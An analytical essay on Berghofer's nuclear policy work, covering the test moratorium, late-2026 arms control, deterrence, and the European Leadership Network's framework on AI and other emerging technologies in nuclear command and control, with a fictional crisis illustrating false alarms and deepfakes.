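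Part of the debate concerns hydronuclear tests, which release a tiny amount of energy from a nuclear chain reaction and are hard to detect. The United States holds itself to a "zero-yield" standard, which prohibits any such release. In 2019 the State Department reported an American assessment that Russia had carried out tests with a nuclear yield, and in 2020 it raised concerns about China's test site at Lop Nur. It repeated its concerns about both countries in 2022 but, according to Berghofer, has reported nothing new since.

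She argues that the United States should keep to the moratorium even if the accusations are true. A 2012 report by the National Research Council concluded that tests of the kind alleged would not help Russia advance its strategic capabilities. Full-scale testing would be much more useful, above all to China, which has carried out fewer than 50 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States and more than 700 by the Soviet Union and Russia. The Americans already have extensive data and a robust programme for maintaining their warheads without explosions, so they would give up an advantage and gain almost nothing. If the test ban collapsed, the NPT might collapse too, and the debates in South Korea and Japan about acquiring nuclear weapons might revive.

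The comparison with China is her best argument because it works even for readers who care only about American power. Her treatment of the small tests is weaker. She concludes that there seems to be little concern about new capabilities, but she also cites a less reassuring 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. According to the report, Russia could use hydronuclear experiments to extend the life of its warheads, and it was unclear how much China would gain.

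Berghofer calls resuming American nuclear tests brinkmanship and doubts that it would strengthen deterrence. She expects it to increase instability and make later agreements harder. Those who say testing would strengthen deterrence include Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. An advocate could add that if Moscow is secretly testing, American restraint looks like weakness. In 2020, the *Washington Post* reported that American officials had discussed resuming tests to gain leverage in arms control talks with Russia and China. That leverage would depend on Russia and China preferring to bargain rather than test, and Berghofer says China would have good reason to test.

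People who want prohibition now would share Berghofer's conclusion but dislike some of her reasons. They would see a moratorium justified by preserving an American lead as part of the inequality they object to. They would begin with the people harmed by tests. In the August 2026 reflections that Baldus and Branea collected, Baldus lists the communities affected by testing among those who have suffered from decisions taken in the name of security. Berghofer also mentions the harm to people and ecosystems, but only near the end.

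Berghofer admits that Europeans can do little about American policy but thinks silence would be irresponsible. She wants them to take a common position, and France and Britain to raise the matter in the P5, at the NPT review conference and in private. She also wants them to ask Washington for its evidence. Trump had accused Pakistan of testing, for example, although the State Department's April 2025 report contained no such claim, and she feared that the accusation alone would worsen relations between Pakistan and India.

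### Arms control in late 2026

Formal arms control has since weakened further. The NPT review conference for which Berghofer had proposed her working papers reached no consensus, and New START has no successor. On the podcast *The Trialogue*, a Russian speaker said that Trump had publicly welcomed Moscow's proposal for continuing after New START but that Washington had not followed up. American officials are also increasingly concerned about China. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) cites one who said China could reach nuclear parity with the United States in four or five years. That prospect makes a treaty with Russia alone less attractive to Washington.

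Hans Blix, the former UN weapons inspector, thinks a successor to New START is unlikely. In the European Leadership Network collection, he suggests parallel promises instead, like those George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1991 to cut their short-range nuclear weapons. He also recommends hotlines, greater openness and fail-safe mechanisms. Berghofer proposes similar measures, which are appealing because they don't require anyone to negotiate or ratify a treaty.

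Such promises are also easy to break or ignore. In the European Leadership Network's *Open letter from the YGLN to President Trump and President Putin*, Berghofer and other members asked the two presidents to declare that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The five recognised nuclear powers issued that declaration in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and Putin soon began making nuclear threats.

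### Nuclear war as a choice

In August 2026, after her visits to Los Alamos and Hiroshima, Berghofer wrote that people in her profession have a duty to remind the powerful that nuclear war is "not an inevitability, but a choice". She writes in the collection by Baldus and Branea that the logic of deterrence can make people feel trapped, but that humans can eliminate the risks as long as they remain in control of nuclear decisions. She fears that the atomic bombings may seem too distant to matter after their hundredth anniversary in 2045.

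The phrase "a choice" describes deliberate use better than the accidents and false alarms she had written about the year before. She probably means that governments choose how many weapons to keep ready and how carefully to check their warning systems.

She also writes that the statistical likelihood of the dangers rises every year. This could mean that each year is riskier than the last, or only that the risk accumulates over time. If the chance of nuclear war were, say, a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one war would be about 10 per cent over ten years and 40 per cent over fifty. The second reading is enough to support her argument, because even a small annual risk becomes hard to accept if the weapons stay indefinitely.

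Defenders of deterrence object to basing policy on visits to Hiroshima. In *Losing Perspective*, Dodge (2025) criticised Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, for a video she made after going there. The best argument for deterrence is that the same horror displayed in the city's museum has kept leaders from using the weapons. Blix, a critic of nuclear arsenals, believes that fear of retaliation has been an almost insurmountable barrier to nuclear use between nuclear-armed states since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Oliver Meier, another ELN colleague of Berghofer's, attributes the absence of nuclear use mostly to luck, which he expects to run out. Eighty years without nuclear use are compatible with both explanations. Berghofer speaks of the grave risks of deterrence but does not say how much of the long peace she attributes to it.

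Berghofer writes in her piece that it is within human power to eliminate nuclear risks, but she does not say whether that would require eliminating the weapons. Campaigners for prohibition could accept nearly everything in the piece and still ask why she leaves that question open. Meier says outright that disarmament is the only sustainable solution. Baldus quotes the Hiroshima survivor Setsuko Thurlow, who told states relying on nuclear weapons, which would include Germany, that they were part of "a system of violence".

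## Work on new technologies and nuclear decisions

Berghofer was writing about cyber attacks on nuclear weapons systems by 2019, but her largest published project on technology, *The Implications of Emerging Technologies in the Euro-Atlantic Space* (Berghofer, Futter and colleagues, 2023), is mostly about other subjects. The book collects fourteen chapters by members of the YGLN. She edited it with Andrew Futter, a professor of international politics at Leicester; Clemens Häusler, a communications executive at Siemens; Maximilian Hoell, then a colleague at the ELN; and Juraj Nosál, who works on cybercrime at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

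### The edited volume

The network began planning the book in late 2020, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine while the book was in progress. The editors write that contributors from east and west kept working together in "a remarkable spirit of collaboration". Three authors worked at universities or institutes in Moscow. None of the biographical notes lists an employer in Ukraine, though some authors may still be Ukrainian. The book is therefore better evidence that Russians could finish a joint project with Westerners during the war than that they could do so with Ukrainians.

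Its first part, on politics and geopolitics, covers illiberal uses of the internet, US-Chinese competition over 5G networks in the Western Balkans, export controls and the switch to new energy sources. The second covers strategic stability and military affairs, including cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and the environmental side of armed conflict. The third, on the economy and society, ranges from online crime to tracing where products come from.

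Berghofer's own chapter, "The Emergence of E-participation Tools: Strengthening Democracy Through Inclusive Debates", is in the first part. It is about taking part in public decisions online, for example through a consultation or a petition, and not about nuclear weapons. The hopeful subtitle fits the case for diversity in her 2021 essay on junior networks. In the gloomier chapter before hers, Pavel Kanevskiy of Lomonosov Moscow State University, who chaired the YGLN from 2018 to 2022, argues that governments, large technology companies and illiberal groups have put the internet's liberalising potential at risk.

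The chapter closest to Berghofer's current job, by Hoell and Sylvia Mishra, covers artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and its implications for the NPT. Berghofer helped edit the volume, but the chapter's conclusions are not necessarily hers.

### The programme and its problem

The technology work that Berghofer took over as programme lead also goes back to 2020, according to the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear and New Technologies*. Other people wrote the main texts of this work, and most of those who built it have moved on. Alice Saltini, who once led the research, is now at the Rhode Island School of Design. Belén Bianco went to the United Nations, and Rishi Paul leads the ELN's programme on deterrence and risk reduction.

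The European Leadership Network accepts that new technologies may give leaders earlier information and a clearer view of events. But it worries that the same technologies could leave less time for decisions and create new ways to misjudge a crisis.

A leader may have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. Software that sorts sensor data quickly could leave more of those minutes for thinking. But this gain disappears if the adversary's forces also move faster, or if officers come to expect a decision as soon as the software has produced its results.

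A second danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Operators may also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct warning because they cannot see how the program produced it. Telling them to be more sceptical would reduce the first mistake but make the second more common, so they need to know when a particular system tends to fail.

The information itself may also be false. An intruder can feed invented data into a warning system, and almost anyone can now fabricate a recording of a head of government. Such fakes do damage even when nobody believes them, because they give people a reason to doubt genuine messages, including an adversary's assurance that it is not attacking.

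The ELN is also working on these problems with two American partners, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. According to the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks*, their joint project is meant to list specific options for making AI safer in nuclear operations.

### How the dangers could combine: an illustration

The following crisis and its numbers are fictional. Two nuclear-armed neighbours, Northland and Southland, are fighting over a border region. A piece of debris hits a Southland satellite that watches for missile launches and also supports the country's conventional forces. The satellite stops transmitting, and Southland's officers suspect an attack.

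Meanwhile, a group that works for neither government has broken into Southland's warning network. It feeds in false data, and the AI software that analyses the data reports with high confidence that Northland has launched missiles. Two minutes later a recording made by the same group appears, in which Northland's president seems to order the strike.

Suppose that before the alarm the chance of a real attack was 1 in 1,000, and that the software detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases where there is none. In 1,000 such situations there would be about one true alarm and ten false ones, so the alarm raises the chance of an attack to only about 9 per cent. If Southland's officers treat the recording as a second, independent and equally reliable piece of evidence, they will put the chance at about 91 per cent. But anyone able to fake the first signal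 could probably fake the second too, in which case the recording adds almost nothing and the chance is still close to 9 per cent.

An officer might work this out in an afternoon, but might not in eight minutes with a screen reporting high confidence. Southland moves its missile launchers out of their bases as a precaution. Northland's satellites detect the move, and its own software issues an accurate warning. Each government now has something real to fear. If Northland's president telephones to explain, Southland may not believe him, because it has just learned that his voice can be faked.

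In this example, people rather than machines make every decision, including any decision to launch, but they have no time to check the information they rely on.

### The Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework

The main text Berghofer inherited, Bianco and Paul's *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (2024), is meant to help governments find such weaknesses in advance. It sets out a Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework covering six technologies: artificial intelligence, autonomous systems and drones, weapons against satellites and other space systems, deepfakes, cyber operations and quantum technologies. The ELN and its partners chose the six after reviewing patents and other literature. They left out hypersonic missiles, partly because some ballistic missiles already travel at hypersonic speed.

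Bianco and Paul look at the combined effects of these technologies, which other studies usually examine one at a time. They think the combined effects are greater than the sum of the individual ones. The illustration gives a reason to agree, because a warning system that can handle bad data and an intelligence service that can handle fake recordings may still fail when the bad data and fake recordings arrive together.

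They divide the risks into three levels. Some are inherent in the technology, such as a program that presents a wrong answer as certain. Others are operational and come from how people use it, such as when staff rely on a system for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it. The third level is strategic, where a government may rush an untested system into service because a rival has one, or grow dependent on private companies that own the technology.

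Against these risks Bianco and Paul offer guardrails of four kinds:

- continuing assessments of how the technologies affect NC3 and nuclear decisions;
- training and awareness-raising for particular groups, such as military operators;
- best practices for leaders, planners and operators;
- pledges, in which a state publicly commits itself to do something or refrain from it.

They designed the guardrails for discussion with the United States, Britain and France. For governments less willing to adopt them, there is a checklist of open-ended questions that a state can use to examine its own systems in private. Bianco and Paul don't name these governments, but Russia and China are the obvious candidates.

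The framework is cautious about deterrence. Bianco and Paul want to reduce the harm new technologies could do "without undermining the substance and practice of deterrence", so a government could adopt every measure and keep all its warheads. Berghofer was similarly cautious when advising Paris and London on fail-safe measures. Bianco and Paul's work also overlaps with hers where they suggest that the Stockholm Initiative study which technological risks belong in fail-safe reviews.

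Some of the technical forecasts are weak. Bianco and Paul write that quantum computers could run 100 trillion times faster than conventional supercomputers. Speed-ups of that size apply only to a few specially chosen problems, and are little indication of how quickly such a machine could analyse a missile warning. The risks from deepfakes, cyber attacks and automation bias are better supported because they require only existing technology.

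Two later publications tried to apply the framework. In *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype "digital twin", a computer model of nuclear decision-making that users could keep updating with new data. They recommended such models for finding weak points but warned that a government might use one to plan for war. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) reported that YGLN members who used the prototype in a workshop tended to trust AI when it confirmed their views and dismiss it when it did not.

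That last finding complicates the usual worry about automation bias. If people trust a machine mainly when it agrees with them, the greatest danger is a false alarm that arrives when leaders already expect an attack. But the evidence is thin. Each group played the same crisis three times, first without the new technologies, then with deepfakes and cyber disruption, and finally with added warnings about possible bias. Since the warnings always came last, practice alone could explain any improvement in the third round.

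### Why would a government take part?

The main doubt about the framework is that it is voluntary for nuclear-armed states, and a state that works through the checklist need not tell anyone what it found. Other governments then could not know whether its systems had become safer, or whether it had done the exercise at all. Pledges are public, but a promise about software is hard to verify because inspectors cannot check code by satellite, as they can missile silos.

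Bianco and Paul answer that negotiations on these technologies are necessary but could take years or even decades, while a government can start on the framework at once without anyone else's consent. They do not want the framework to replace talks. They also expect it to help states without nuclear weapons, which could use its questions to press the nuclear powers in meetings on the NPT. They concede that its success depends mainly on whether politicians and military operators accept it.

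This is a good reason not to wait for a treaty, but it does not explain why a reluctant government would act. Self-interest might be enough in some cases. A false alarm endangers the country whose system produces it, so even a secretive government has reason to train its operators and look for faults. It has much less reason to delay its own system if it believes a rival is about to deploy a similar one. Bianco and Paul list competition between states as a cause of hasty deployment, and this competition also discourages voluntary restraint.

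Fail-safe reviews make a similar demand on governments, and their record is not encouraging either. Pogrebna and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the other four recognised nuclear powers had not followed the United States in conducting such a review.

### What Berghofer has said about artificial intelligence

Berghofer has put little on record about artificial intelligence, probably because most of her writing dates from before she took over the technology work. Her talks and interviews may contain more on the subject than her published texts, but the clearest examples are three podcast appearances and one sentence in an essay.

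Berghofer first appeared in October 2024, when she was interviewed for an episode of the European Leadership Network's *Ok, Doomer! The NEVER podcast* (2024) about nuclear weapons and new technology. Her segment covered the history of fail-safe reviews and what had changed since the first American one in the early 1990s. In the same episode, Bianco introduced the technology project, and Paul discussed the framework with two other guests.

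By the time the European Leadership Network's podcast *Ok, Doomer!* returned in August 2026, Berghofer was in charge of work on new technologies and nuclear decisions. In the episode "Nuclear bombs and bots", released on 11 August, she joined the presenters Bekki Field and Edan Simpson to explain what counts as a new technology and why it matters for nuclear policy, then came back at the end to review the discussion. The episode notes describe these topics but include no quotations from her.

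The notes also mention two more contentious questions: whether experts dwell on the risks of new technologies and overlook their benefits, and how important it is to train military staff to recognise biases that come from using AI. The presenters put these to Saltini and to Ksenija Trajkovska, an analyst at the firm Fenix Insight, so the answers are theirs, not Berghofer's. Berghofer appeared again a week later to explain fail-safe measures and the ELN's work with its Asian counterpart on how nuclear-armed states understand them.

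In her August 2026 essay reflecting on Hiroshima, Berghofer wrote that people can eliminate nuclear risks "as long as humans remain in control of nuclear decision-making". Baldus and Branea had invited contributors to consider, among other things, how artificial intelligence could change military decisions. Her condition is probably a reference to that, although her essay never mentions AI.

The condition can also be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, a human must give the order to launch. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on roughly this in 2024, when they said that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes their non-binding understanding but warns that it draws attention away from a harder problem, which is that AI elsewhere in the command system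 may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know.

On the stronger reading, the person giving the order must also be able to judge whether the information behind it is true. Southland's leaders would meet only the weaker standard. Berghofer's support for fail-safe reviews of the whole command system suggests that she would want the stronger one, though she has not said so explicitly. It is also unclear from the sentence about human control how much AI she would accept in early warning or in advice to leaders.
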